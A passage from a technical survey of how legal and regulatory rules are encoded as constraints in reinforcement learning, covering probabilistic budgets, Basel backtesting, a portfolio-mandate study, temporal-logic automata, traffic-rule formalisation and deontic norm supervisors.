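with $q=1$ if the budget ends below zero and $q=0$ otherwise. Take an agent with two days left and a 2% chance of a breach on each. If it has one permitted breach left, its chance of overspending is 0.04%. If it has none left, the chance is 3.96%, about a hundred times as high.

Lu and Yi prove that learning under such a limit needs no more data than their lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. The amount grows with $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the margin by which the policy should beat the permitted probability, so halving the margin quadruples this part of the data. The proof assumes a planner that can solve the constrained problem, but they don't guarantee that such a planner would run in reasonable time.

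In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) limit the probability of a violation during training. Each update moves in the direction that most improves the reward without, as far as the estimates show, pushing that probability over its limit. They used this method to train control policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, and both policies worked on the real machines without further training. They acknowledge that the practical version doesn't meet all the assumptions of the theory. Following the theory would also take a very large number of runs. To estimate a probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence for a single update, one of their two conditions on sample size alone requires about 88,000 runs, or 88,000 simulated years of trading if each run covers a year.

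### 250 trading days

Choosing between these limits is a legal decision because it changes the permitted conduct by a factor of about a hundred. We take a year of 250 trading days and initially assume that breaches on different days are independent.

A budget of 2% of days allows an average of five breach days in a 250-day year. An agent that breaches on exactly 2% of days on average will have no breach days in only 0.6% of years, more than five in 38%, and ten or more in 3%. The agent complies even in the years with ten or more, because the limit applies to the expected number of breach days.

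A 5% limit on the chance of any breach in the year is much stricter. If $p$ is the chance of a breach on one day, the rule requires

$$1-(1-p)^{250}\le 0.05,$$

so $p$ can be at most about 0.02%, or roughly one breach day in twenty years. Dividing 5% by 250 also gives 0.02%, and an agent that keeps to that figure is safe even if the days are not independent, since the chance of at least one breach can't exceed the sum of the daily chances. When breaches cluster, that figure is stricter than necessary. If they always came in blocks of ten days, a daily rate of about 0.2% would still meet the yearly limit.

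Nobody could confirm a daily breach rate of 0.02% from a trading record, because even if days were independent, it would take about 15,000 trading days without a breach, or 60 years, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low. The evidence has to come from simulation, so its reliability is limited by the simulator's accuracy.

Banking has an actual rule that counts over 250 days, but it doesn't match any row of the table. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* lets banks use their own models, subject to tests, to calculate capital requirements for market risk. Every day the model gives a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred, and a day with a larger loss is an exception. With up to four exceptions in 250 days, the bank's capital multiplier is 1.50. It rises to 1.70 at five exceptions and 1.92 at nine. At ten it reaches 2.00,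 and the supervisor may forbid the model. A US version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) has banks count exceptions once a quarter over the preceding 250 business days.

This rule limits the actual number of exceptions in one window, and for most of the range it charges for exceptions instead of banning them. A perfectly accurate model would produce 2.5 exceptions on average and, if days are independent, would have an 11% chance of producing five or more. The Basel Committee accepts that accurate models, as well as inaccurate ones, can produce between five and nine exceptions.

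Translating the rule into an ordinary CMDP budget would lose most of it. The fifth exception raises the multiplier by 0.20 and the sixth by only 0.06, so an agent with four past exceptions has more reason for caution than one with five. To learn this, the agent needs the dates of past exceptions in its state, as with the rolling spending cap. The rule also counts a day as an exception if the bank can't compute that day's loss or the forecast. A cost function written without that clause could easily return zero when its input is missing.

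### An investment mandate for ten funds

In a portfolio study presented in November 2026, Yıldız and colleagues test how well training alone can keep an agent within a limit that applies every day. The agent divides its money among ten exchange-traded funds (five for equities, three for bonds and two for commodities) and rebalances daily. It observes 44 features: four technical indicators for each fund, an index of expected market volatility, and three features that encode the market regime. Six rules apply, with thresholds that depend on the regime.

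| Rule | Bull | Bear | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum concentration (sum of squared weights) | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Minimum equities | 40% | 15% | 0% |
| Maximum equities | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Minimum bonds | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Maximum bonds | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Minimum commodities | 0% | 5% | 15% |

Yıldız and colleagues trained each version five times on data from 2005 to 2020. They then tested it on data from January 2021 to May 2026, with nothing correcting its choices. A day counted as a breach if the portfolio broke any rule.

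Their method adds a term to the training objective. For each of the six rules, it converts the slack, which is the distance between the portfolio and the threshold, into a score between 0 and 1. For example, in a crisis, equities may be at most 30% of the portfolio. A portfolio with 28% or less scores 1, one with 32% scores about 0.37, and one with 40% scores about 0.01. The method multiplies the six scores and averages the product over eight portfolios drawn at random from the policy. The added term is the negative logarithm of that average, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$.

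The rules are simple formulas in the portfolio's weights, so the software can calculate directly how to shift each weight to raise the score, without waiting for market returns or estimating long-run consequences. A reward penalty, by contrast, reaches the policy mixed with those returns. The score stops rising once a rule holds by two percentage points, so it doesn't push the portfolio any further. The method also prevents the score from affecting how widely the policy explores, because the policy could otherwise raise its score just by exploring less.

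| Strategy | Days in breach | Crisis days in breach | Total return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, without regime label | 96.2% | 100% | 115.7% | 0.76 |
| Unconstrained, with regime label | 97.9% | 98.1% | 92.2% | 0.69 |
| Reward penalty | 33.4% | 56.5% | 58.7% | 0.74 |
| Proposed term ($\lambda=0.15$) | 4.8% | 25.2% | 39.8% | 0.60 |
| Equal weights, no learning | 7.2% | 100% | 69.5% | 0.88 |
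| Rule-following allocator, no learning | 0% | 0% | 58.1% | 0.80 |

The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to volatility. The first two rows show that telling the agent about the regime doesn't help unless training rewards compliance. The unconstrained agent with the regime label even raised its equity share when it should have cut it, from 55% in bull markets to 68% in crises.

The fall from 33.4% to 4.8% comes from an uneven comparison, because Yıldız and colleagues tested the reward penalty at only one weight and their own term at six. Their term produced breaches on 22.9% of days at the lowest weight and between 4.8% and 7.3% at the others. A better-tuned penalty might have closed part of the gap. They also did not test the Lagrangian method, although they argue against CMDPs because high returns can offset violations. That objection applies to a budget above zero, but a budget of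 zero allows no violations, however high the return. Whether a Lagrangian method could learn to meet a zero budget here remains untested.

In another experiment, Yıldız and colleagues kept the method but moved the thresholds in steps until the regimes shared more permitted portfolios. Breach days fell from 4.8% to 4.2%, then to 0.33% and finally to zero, while the difference in equity share between regimes shrank from 26 percentage points to 1. The policy had settled on a portfolio that satisfied every regime. The researchers call this the "safe-harbor effect", and compliance figures alone would not reveal it. A client who wanted the fund to become more defensive in a crisis would see no breaches in the compliance report, even though the portfolio would barely change.

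The equal-weight portfolio always holds 50% equities, 30% bonds and 20% commodities. This satisfies the bull and bear rules but breaks the crisis rules, so its 7.2% breach rate is the share of crisis days. The trained policy's headline rate of 4.8% is a modest improvement. The policy complied on about three quarters of crisis days, though this varied widely between training runs. It also added breaches in the other regimes, mostly in bull markets, that equal weights would have avoided.

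Compliance did make results steadier. The average loss on the worst 5% of days fell from about 3% to 1.7%, and the total return varied by about 6 percentage points between training runs instead of more than 50. Yıldız and colleagues attribute the lower return to a conservative mandate in a period that favoured equities. But the rule-following allocator earned 58.1% under the same rules, so the mandate can't be the whole explanation. They also say that random exploration was so strong that the policy learned little about which funds to hold within each asset class. All the returns leave out trading costs, which would have hurt the unconstrained agents most because they traded far more.

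For a mandate that treats each breach as a compliance event, 4.8% is a failure. It amounts to about 12 breach days in a 250-day year, more than twice what the 2% budget allows. The remaining breaches were fairly shallow, with a median of 4.6 percentage points against about 20 for the unconstrained agents. That would matter if the mandate penalized larger excesses more heavily, but it counts only breach days. Yıldız and colleagues accept that a production system would need a component that corrects the portfolio before it trades, and they see their policy as needing fewer corrections. The rule-following allocator already works that way. It starts from equal weights, moves them into the bands for the current regime, and had no breach on any test day, judged by the same regime labels.

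## Rules about order and timing: temporal logic and automata

A cost in a constrained MDP depends on one state and one action, but some rules also depend on earlier events. Suppose the company decides that after the bank flags a payment to a supplier, the program may not pay that supplier again until someone has reviewed the case. A €4,000 payment may be allowed on Monday and forbidden on Wednesday because the bank raised a flag on Tuesday. Temporal logic expresses such rules precisely, and an automaton provides the memory needed to check them.

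### The flagged payment

Three propositions describe what happens with one supplier at each step: "pay", "flag" and "review". In linear temporal logic (LTL), the rule is

$$G\bigl(\text{flag}\rightarrow(\neg\text{pay}\;\,W\;\,\text{review})\bigr).$$

$G$ ("globally") means the rest of the formula holds at every step. The arrow means "if … then", and $\neg$ means "not". $W$ ("weak until") means the part before it holds at every step until the part after it comes true, or forever if it never does. LTL also has $F$ ("finally", at this or some later step), $X$ ("at the next step") and $U$, a stronger "until" that requires the second part to come true eventually.

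$U$ requires someone to carry out the review, whereas $W$ lets the company leave a flag unreviewed forever as long as it never pays the supplier again. If the software logs a payment and its flag in the same step, the flagged payment itself breaks the formula. Putting $X$ after the arrow fixes this by starting the ban one step later.

The automaton for the rule has three states. The table gives its next state after each event.

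| Present state | Payment | Flag | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | Review pending | Clear |
| Review pending | Violated | Review pending | Clear |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Suppose the events are payment, flag, review, payment, flag, payment, review. Starting from "clear", the automaton moves through clear, review pending, clear, clear, review pending, violated and violated. The first two payments are lawful and the third is a breach, which the late review doesn't undo.

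### Pairing the automaton with the environment

To use the rule in reinforcement learning, developers pair each environment state $s$ with an automaton state $q$. If $L(s,a,s')$ is the event that a transition produces and $\delta$ is the table above, the new transition probabilities are

$$P_\otimes\bigl((s',q')\,|\,(s,q),a\bigr)=\begin{cases}P(s'|s,a)&\text{if }q'=\delta\bigl(q,L(s,a,s')\bigr)\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

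In this product MDP, the rule depends only on the current pair and forbids payment while $q$ is "review pending". Masks, costs and budgets then work as they do for any other rule.

The product has up to $|S|\times|Q|$ states, so a three-state automaton can turn 10,000 environment states into 30,000. Each supplier needs its own automaton, and 20 suppliers have $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. Merging all combinations that contain a violation into one state still leaves about a million, each paired with 10,000 environment states. That is too many for a linear program, which lists every state. A gate can still handle 20 suppliers because it stores only 20 values and updates them one at a time, and a neural network can take the same values as inputs.

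The cost must also be defined carefully. If each step in "violated" costs 1, a breach in January uses far more of the budget than the same breach in December. If only entering the state costs 1, unlawful payments after the first add no cost. For a budget that counts breaches, the automaton should assign a cost of 1 to each unlawful payment and then return to "review pending".

Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) gave an early account of this approach in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Their translation function turns each transition into a symbol, the automaton moves on that symbol, and a cost function assigns a cost to the state it reaches. The policy also receives the automaton's state. A cost that appears only at the breach gives the learner little warning, so they tried adding cost when the agent moves closer to a breach and subtracting it when the agent moves away.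 In the payment example, a flag would add a small cost and a review would remove it.

Quint and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, where the rule was to avoid touching hazards. Showing the policy the automaton's state lowered the cost accumulated over training in 11 of 12 tasks. They report that the method achieved both higher return and lower cost than the baseline in 6 of the 12, based on cost over the whole of training. The number falls to four if the comparison uses violations at the end of training instead. The test also provides little evidence about memory, since whether a robot is touching a hazard depends only on the present. The automaton's state mainly summarized how close the nearest hazard was.

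Their Atari experiments used rules that need memory, such as a ban on moving in the same direction four times in a row. For a hard constraint, the software tries the chosen action on the automaton and, if it leads to a violation, takes the next-best action. Agents with this check never broke a rule during evaluation. When the check ran only in training, agents in Space Invaders broke the direction rule 14.6 times per 100 steps, compared with 10.9 for agents trained without any constraint. As with action masks, the policy had come to rely on the check. Looking one step ahead was enough only because these rules always left a permitted action. If rules can leave the agent with no permitted action, the check needs a model of what comes later, as a shield does.

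### Runs that end and runs that don't

The stronger version of the payment rule, which uses $U$, has the same three states but a different test for passing. A run that ends on 31 December passes if it ends in "clear". A run that never ends has no final state, so it passes if it visits "clear" infinitely often.

*Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that must satisfy an ω-regular rule with probability 1. These are the rules that a finite automaton can decide on infinite runs, and they include everything LTL can express. A safety rule requires every state to be in an allowed set, a reachability rule requires some state to be in a target set, and a fairness rule requires infinitely many visits to the target set. Pairing the environment with a suitable automaton turns any ω-regular rule into a fairness rule.

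For safety rules, a best policy exists whenever the agent can comply. Zeitler and colleagues show that for the other kinds of rules, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each day it puts off a review, earns nothing afterwards, and must eventually carry out the review. With $\gamma=0.9$, waiting $k$ days earns $10(1-0.9^k)$. Each extra day adds a little more, but only an agent that never does the review earns the full 10, and that breaks the rule. Waiting 44 days comes within 0.1 of the full amount.

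They prove that a policy within any chosen distance of the best possible reward can be found in polynomial time if the MDP is known. Their proof uses the same kind of delay: the agent follows the most profitable policy for $k$ steps and then switches to one that meets the rule. A regulator would probably object to this, because when a duty only has to be met "eventually", optimisation will delay compliance as long as the tolerance permits. A legal duty to act should therefore come with a deadline.

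Where the MDP is unknown, they add a penalty to the reward for breaking the rule. In their aircraft experiments it was

$$-\frac{r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{T}},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step and $T$ is the length of the episode. With $r_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $T=200$, the penalty is about −746. Even if it arrives at the last step, it cancels all the reward the agent could have earned. But the formula contains no probability, so a policy with a very small chance of a breach can still come out ahead, as in Besanson's counterexample.

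In the three aircraft tasks, an agent followed a leader by switching between a safe controller and an experimental one, and earned reward for using the experimental one. It also had to reach a target region without coming too close to the leader. The second task added obstacles. In the third, two aircraft had to keep returning to the region. The researchers approximated this requirement by ending each episode at random after both aircraft had visited.

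On the three tasks, agents penalised only for unsafe behaviour met the full requirements in 2%, 20% and 0% of episodes. When missing the target was also penalised, the best policies from the standard algorithm proximal policy optimisation met them in 100% of episodes on every task. These policies used the experimental controller less, on 53% of steps instead of 78% in the first task and 59% instead of 99% in the third. Constrained policy optimisation succeeded only on the first task, but it trained for about 2 million steps, compared with about 8 million for the others.

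### Margins and deadlines

LTL gives a yes or no, and its steps have no fixed length. Metric temporal logic attaches time intervals to the operators, so that

$$G\bigl(\text{flag}\rightarrow F_{[0,5]}\,\text{review}\bigr)$$

requires a review within five days of each flag. Signal temporal logic (STL) also has intervals, and applies them to quantities such as speed or distance.

In STL, a run's robustness is a number that shows by how much the run meets or breaks a rule. If a car must always stay at least 30 m behind another, and its gaps are 42, 35 and 31 m, the margins are 12, 5 and 1 m. Robustness is the smallest margin for an "always" rule, here 1, and the largest for an "at some point" rule. A negative value means a breach, so a gap of 28 m at any step would give this "always" rule a robustness of −2 or less. Robustness gives an optimiser a direction to improve in, which a yes-or-no result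 doesn't.

Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, enforce STL rules throughout training and leave them out of the reward. In one of their examples, a drone surveys an area but must regularly visit a charger mounted on a moving vehicle. Their method works out how much time the drone can spare:

$$\text{slack}=\tau-\frac{\text{distance}+u_{\text{target}}\,\tau}{u_{\max}-d_{\max}},$$

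where $\tau$ is the time left, $u_{\text{target}}$ and $u_{\max}$ are the top speeds of the charger and the drone, and $d_{\max}$ is the strongest disturbance, such as wind. Suppose the charger is 60 m away and can move at 1 m/s, the drone can fly at 5 m/s against wind of up to 1 m/s, and 20 seconds remain. In the worst case the drone has to cover 80 m at 4 m/s, which takes exactly 20 seconds, so the slack is zero and it must leave now. When the policy would use up the slack, the software corrects its chosen movement. The guarantee assumes that the drone can move at once in any direction, which suits a drone better than a car.

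A timed automaton uses clocks to represent deadlines. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to reward machines, which are automata that give a reward or penalty when they change state. A plain reward machine can reward a review that follows a flag, while the timed version can start a clock at the flag and give the reward only if the review happens within five days. The agent's actions include waiting, so it can learn when to act as well as what to do.

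Timing can matter even when two runs take the same actions and last equally long. In an example from Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, two agents follow the same route and wait three time units in total. One spends the last unit of waiting in a place that costs 1, and the other in a place that costs 4. With $\gamma=0.9$, their returns are about 6.4 and 5.1.

Clocks add a limited number of states because all values beyond the largest number in the rule are equivalent. If the clock counts whole days, the five-day rule splits "review pending" into six states, one for each value from 0 to 5, and the automaton grows from three states to eight. Clocks that measure continuous time have infinitely many values, so the researchers either divide time into small steps or consider only delays close to whole numbers. The second method often produced higher returns in tasks with long waits. Returns also improved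 consistently when the algorithm reused each experience with other clock readings, so that the agent could also learn from one review on day 3 what a review on day 6 would have earned.

Like any other reward, a timed reward machine only puts a price on lateness.

### Automata that are too large to build

Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) point out in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* that the complexity of translating an LTL formula can grow double-exponentially with the number of propositions. Growth of $2^{2^n}$, for example, gives 16 for two propositions and 65,536 for four. Some rules, such as "do errand A any number of times, then errand B equally often", have no finite automaton because it would need a separate state for every possible count.

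Brozovich and colleagues' method learns a substitute for the automaton's state. One network, the predictor, estimates from the run so far the probability that the run will satisfy the specification. The policy receives the predictor's internal features along with the environment's state. They prove that these features are sufficient if the predictor is accurate enough and any two automaton states lead to clearly different probabilities of success.

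In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to keep visiting two landmarks, go to a third whenever it had entered a fourth, and avoid a danger zone and another robot. The new method earned 0.0905 on average, compared with 0.0724 and 0.0566 for two methods that were given the automaton. Its lead over the runner-up is not very secure, because each method had only five training runs and the runner-up's results had a spread of 0.0216. The gap was much larger on the two errands, where the new method reached an average count of 7.37. In four of its five runs, the agent learned to do each errand nine times, and in the fifth it stopped at one. The best automaton-based method reached 2, even though its automaton had 137 states and allowed counts up to 15.

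A simple classifier recovered the true automaton state from the predictor's features 99.6% of the time for the robot and 94% for the errands. That is accurate enough to guide a policy but not to enforce a ban on payments. Training the predictor required a program that could judge whether a finished run satisfied the rule. For the errands, that program needs only a counter and a record of whether errand B has begun, so a gate could enforce the rule more easily by tracking the same two values.

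### A safe distance on the motorway

Road traffic is the regulated field where researchers have used temporal logic most fully. German law requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), combined the German road traffic regulation with the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and legal advice. They wrote each rule first in plain language, so that lawyers could check it, and then in metric temporal logic. Their safe-distance rule is

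$$\begin{aligned}G\bigl(&\text{same\_lane}\wedge\text{in\_front}\wedge\neg O_{[0,t_c]}(\text{cut\_in}\wedge P\,\neg\text{cut\_in})\\&\rightarrow\text{safe\_distance}\bigr),\end{aligned}$$

and the car must satisfy it with respect to every other vehicle within sensor range.

"Same_lane" is true if the two vehicles share at least one lane. "In_front" is true if the other vehicle's rear is ahead of the car's front bumper. "Cut_in" is true if the other vehicle occupies more than one lane, including the car's, and both its position and its heading show that it is moving towards the car's lane. $P$ refers to the previous step, so "cut_in and previously not cut_in" is true at the moment a cut-in begins. $O_{[0,t_c]}$ ("once") means that this happened within the last $t_c$ seconds, with $t_c$ set to 3. The car must therefore keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane unless that vehicle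 began cutting in during the last three seconds. The exemption does not apply if the car caused the short gap by changing lanes itself.

The last predicate compares the gap with

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v^2}{2|a|}-\frac{v_p^2}{2|a_p|}+v\,t_d,$$

where $v$ and $v_p$ are the speeds of the car and the vehicle ahead, $a$ and $a_p$ are their strongest braking, and $t_d$ is the car's reaction time. With both at 30 m/s (108 km/h), braking of 10 and 10.5 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the safe distance is about 11 m. A reaction time of one second would make it about 32 m. Much of the rule's legal content therefore lies in numbers that the paper lists as user-defined parameters. A noisy sensor can change the rule too. If "cut_in" flickers off and on again, the formula registers a new cut-in and the three seconds start again.

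Maierhofer and colleagues applied their rules to recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them from a dataset of German motorway traffic filmed by drones. Only 63% of the vehicles kept the safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limit, and 37% obeyed every rule tested. A car that follows the formula strictly would drive differently from many of the cars around it, even with the short reaction time. Several rules were never broken only because the situations they cover never arose, so the recordings were no test of whether those formulas detect a breach.

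Other systems have since adopted the rule. *SanDRA* (2025) rewrites it in LTL for finite runs and uses it to check driving decisions proposed by a language model, on the grounds that a rule in the prompt can be read in more than one way. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, formalizes rules for right of way and traffic lights. Formal rules still cover only part of traffic law. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive formal set, and a survey by Manas, Keser and Knoll, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), reports that researchers often start with a subset, such as motorway rules, because encoding a whole traffic code is laborious.

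### Ranking rules that conflict

Sometimes no manoeuvre obeys every rule. If a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, a car must either leave its lane or stop making progress. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (April 2026), Halder, Kiltz and colleagues rank the rules and choose the plan that breaks the least important ones.

As with the suppliers' delays, a strict order would let a negligible difference on a higher rule outweigh everything below it. Halder and colleagues therefore sort violations into levels, much as the company could round delays to whole days. For the broken-down vehicle, the order is to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in lane. The levels for five possible plans are:

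| Plan | Collision | Lack of progress | Out of lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass without fully returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass and stay out | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in lane with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The score multiplies the levels by 32, 4 and 1. Each weight is larger than the worst possible total from the rules below it, so the highest-ranked plan always has the lowest score, and an ordinary optimiser can minimise that single number.

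These weights enforce strict priorities only when each plan has a definite outcome, so they don't contradict Skalse and Abate's result that a single reward can't express strict priorities. A 1% chance of a collision adds only 0.32 to the expected score, while briefly leaving the lane adds 1, so an optimiser that minimises the expected score would risk the collision to stay in the lane. The planner avoids this by assuming that every other vehicle keeps its current velocity.

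Standard robustness was also a poor measure because it reflects only the worst moment. A car that leaves its lane by one metre and returns gets the same value as one that stays a metre outside. The researchers use a measure that combines the size of a violation with its duration.

The full test had 12 ranked rules. The car's physical limits came first, followed by avoiding collisions, making way for an ambulance, keeping clear of obstacles, safe following distance, staying in lane, right of way and speed. Traffic flow, comfort and the schedule came last. The safe-distance rule keeps the cut-in exception, but its window is ten steps of 0.2 seconds, so it lasts two seconds instead of three.

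Over 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios, the new planner took 0.38 seconds on average. The usual method, which optimises the rules one after another, took 4.9 seconds and found no plan in 51.3% of scenarios. Where both methods found a plan, the plans were nearly equal in quality. The usual method's failures are partly due to the sampling solver used for both methods, since a random sample rarely matches exactly the values already fixed for higher-priority rules. The new planner is still too slow to replan at every 0.2-second step, and the researchers have not yet tested it on a real car.

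The order of the rules is a legal choice as much as a technical one. In this ranking, staying in lane comes before right of way, so a car that can't do both will enter an intersection ahead of a vehicle with priority, provided that it expects no collision and obeys the higher-ranked rules. A court might well disagree with that order. Some of these priority orderings, which Manas and colleagues call "rulebooks", put several rules in the same class, so nobody has to decide which of two similar rules matters more. Halder and colleagues want an operator or an automated check to approve each deliberate violation before the car carries it out. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

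## Obligations, exceptions and duties after a breach

Halder and colleagues' planner breaks a traffic rule only when it can't obey them all, and then keeps the breach small. Law often goes further and creates new duties after a breach. For example, a driver who hits a parked car must stop and leave an address. Law also contains permissions that override prohibitions, such as a doctor's permission to share a record when the patient consents. Legal duties can conflict, as when a court orders the release of a record that a contract keeps confidential. A plain safety rule has none of these features. It only sorts behaviour into safe and unsafe, and gives no guidance once something unsafe has happened.

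### One disclosure

Suppose a hospital's program answers requests for information under two rules: it must not disclose a patient's record, and if it does, it must notify the patient within three steps. In temporal logic, the first rule is $G\neg\text{disclose}$. If the program discloses a record at step 5, this formula is false for the whole run, whatever the program does later.

| Run | First rule | Second rule | Both joined by "and" | Breaches |
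|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | True | True | True | 0 |
| Disclosure at step 5, notice at step 7 | False | True | False | 1 |
| Disclosure at step 5, no notice | False | False | False | 2 |

Neither the first rule nor the joint formula distinguishes the program that notifies from the one that does not. If training maximises the probability of satisfying the joint formula, the program has no incentive to notify, because that probability is zero from step 5 onwards. If sending a notice reduces its reward at all, the program will not send one.

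Rewriting the rules as "either never disclose, or disclose and notify" gives the program a reason to send a notice after a disclosure. But it also lets the program disclose any record and still comply fully, as long as it sends a notice. The ban on disclosure and the duty to notify have to stay separate rules, with a count of breaches for each.

### Obligations in logic

In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, $O(a\,|\,b)$ means "$a$ is obligatory when $b$ holds" and $P(a\,|\,b)$ means "$a$ is permitted when $b$ holds". The hospital's rules are $O(\neg\text{disclose})$ and $O(\text{notify}\,|\,\text{disclose})$. The second is a contrary-to-duty obligation, an obligation that arises when someone violates another obligation. Unlike $G\neg\text{disclose}$, $O(\neg\text{disclose})$ is still true after a disclosure, because it describes what should happen rather than what does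 happen.

Duties that apply after a breach cause problems in simple deontic logics. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, gives the well-known example "do not kill, but if you kill, kill gently." In the simplest systems, an obligation extends to everything it logically implies. Killing gently implies killing, so a murderer would be obliged to kill.

Neufeld uses defeasible deontic logic, in which most rules hold only until a stronger one overrides them. A permission works as a "defeater", so having the patient's consent on file lifts the ban on disclosure without making disclosure obligatory. When duties conflict, the specification lists which rule takes priority, for example the court order over the contract. The logic also has "counts-as" rules, which are needed because a ban on violating patient privacy doesn't mention any particular file.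 The system can detect the breach only if it has a rule that opening file X counts as violating patient privacy.

### A theorem prover beside the agent

The normative supervisor that Neufeld describes combines these rules with labels for the current state, such as "consent on file", and runs a theorem prover on them. It finds a violation when the prover can prove that something is obligatory but can't prove that it is true.

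The supervisor can filter a trained agent's actions by removing every action that would cause a violation or, if all of them would, keeping those that cause the fewest. But the agent has not learned the norms, so it may reach situations where every available action violates one. In one of Neufeld's examples, a self-driving car follows a one-way street to a private road, where it can only trespass or reverse illegally. A car that took the norm into account when planning its route could have gone another way.

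The supervisor can instead score actions during training, as Neufeld introduced in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022). The agent learns from a second reward, a fixed penalty for any action that breaks a norm. Training ranks this reward above the ordinary one instead of adding the two, so the size of the penalty doesn't matter.

The fixed penalty failed on a contrary-to-duty obligation. In Neufeld's test, a simulated merchant crosses a map, collecting wood and ore to sell at a market. It must stay out of dangerous areas, and if bandits attack it there, it must negotiate, which it can do by giving up its goods. The merchant could not avoid the first dangerous area, and it fought the bandits there because fighting and negotiating incurred the same penalty and fighting let it keep its goods. It behaved like the hospital program that has disclosed a record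 and stays silent. When the merchant also counted the norms each action would break, it negotiated, because fighting broke two and negotiating broke one.

The agent first minimises the expected number of steps that contain a violation, with later steps discounted, and uses the count of violations only to break ties. It would therefore prefer one step that breaks five norms to two steps that break one each. On a map with four dangerous areas, the merchant deliberately entered one that it could have avoided, because the alternative route led through two others. Neufeld presents this as an advantage, but a regulator might not accept a deliberate breach to prevent two later ones, so a specification should state whether the agent may do this.

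Running the prover at every step is slow, so Neufeld computed the violations for every combination of relevant labels and actions in advance. This took about half a second and cut the time for 3,000 training episodes from 4.5 seconds to 0.02. This table of violations doubles in size with each new label, so 20 labels would need about a million entries per action. The supervisor also cannot express deadlines. To use it for the three-step notice, the hospital would have to add a countdown to the state and a rule requiring the program to notify when the countdown reaches its last step.

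The filter is more useful to an auditor because it can record each violation along with the facts, the norms and the available alternatives. A policy trained on the scores keeps none of this information. Neufeld suggests rerunning the prover whenever such a policy chooses an action that violates a norm, to produce the same report.

### Restraining bolts

A restraining bolt pairs temporal-logic formulas with rewards for satisfying them. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) explains why this works badly for conditional norms. A rule such as "if you disclose, notify" is true at every step where the agent discloses nothing. The agent therefore earns the reward at each of those steps, and can earn more by prolonging the run.

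They calculated the effect for a merchant that may not take wood from a tree. With $\gamma=0.9$, the merchant leaves the wood alone only if the reward per compliant step is above about 103. But if the reward is above about 60, the merchant stays in a dangerous area and collects it while making futile attempts to escape, so no reward works. A penalty for taking wood still has to exceed 103, but it has no upper limit, because staying put no longer earns anything.

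A normative restraining bolt therefore attaches penalties to formulas that describe violations. For the hospital these are

$$F\,\text{disclose}\quad\text{and}\quad F\bigl(\text{disclose}\wedge(\neg\text{notify}\;U\;\text{deadline})\bigr),$$

where "deadline" comes true on the fourth step after a disclosure. Suppose the penalties are 100 and 40, and a notice costs 5. After a disclosure, the program can't recover the 100, but it can still avoid the 40. Discounted at 0.9 over four steps, that is worth about 26, so the program notifies.

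Software turns each formula into an automaton and resets the automaton after a violation so that the next violation can be counted. For a duty with a deadline, the automaton returns to its initial state. A program that misses the deadline therefore incurs a penalty of 40 once, with no further penalty for never notifying. Real duties often outlast their deadlines. For example, a company that misses the 72-hour limit for reporting a data breach under EU law must still report it and explain the delay. The specification therefore needs a third norm that penalises every further step without a notice.

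The next version, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, won a distinguished paper award at the AI conference IJCAI in 2025. It treats each norm as a separate objective in multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL). The agent learns a separate estimate of future violations for each norm, so its designers can switch a norm off by setting its weight to zero. The paper proves that if every state has an action that is best for all the norms at once, some policy minimises the discounted number of violations of every norm. Where norms conflict, the designers rank them, and an algorithm computes the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking.

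Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), written by two of the researchers, describes a test of such a conflict. A merchant had to avoid dangerous areas and reach the market by a deadline, and the deadline ranked higher. It entered one dangerous area because it would otherwise have been stuck at the start. It then avoided a second, although crossing it would have let it collect more resources.

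Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler report in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (KR 2026) that computing the penalties exactly took up to 256 GB of memory for two norms in a small environment. They instead tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 for each set of norms and picked the best. This let them train neural networks with two standard algorithms, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

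They also dropped the strict ranking of norms, which would keep a self-driving car in the garage if avoiding collisions came first. Their selection score weights each rank ten times as heavily as the one below it, so a large improvement on a lower norm can outweigh a tiny loss on a higher one.

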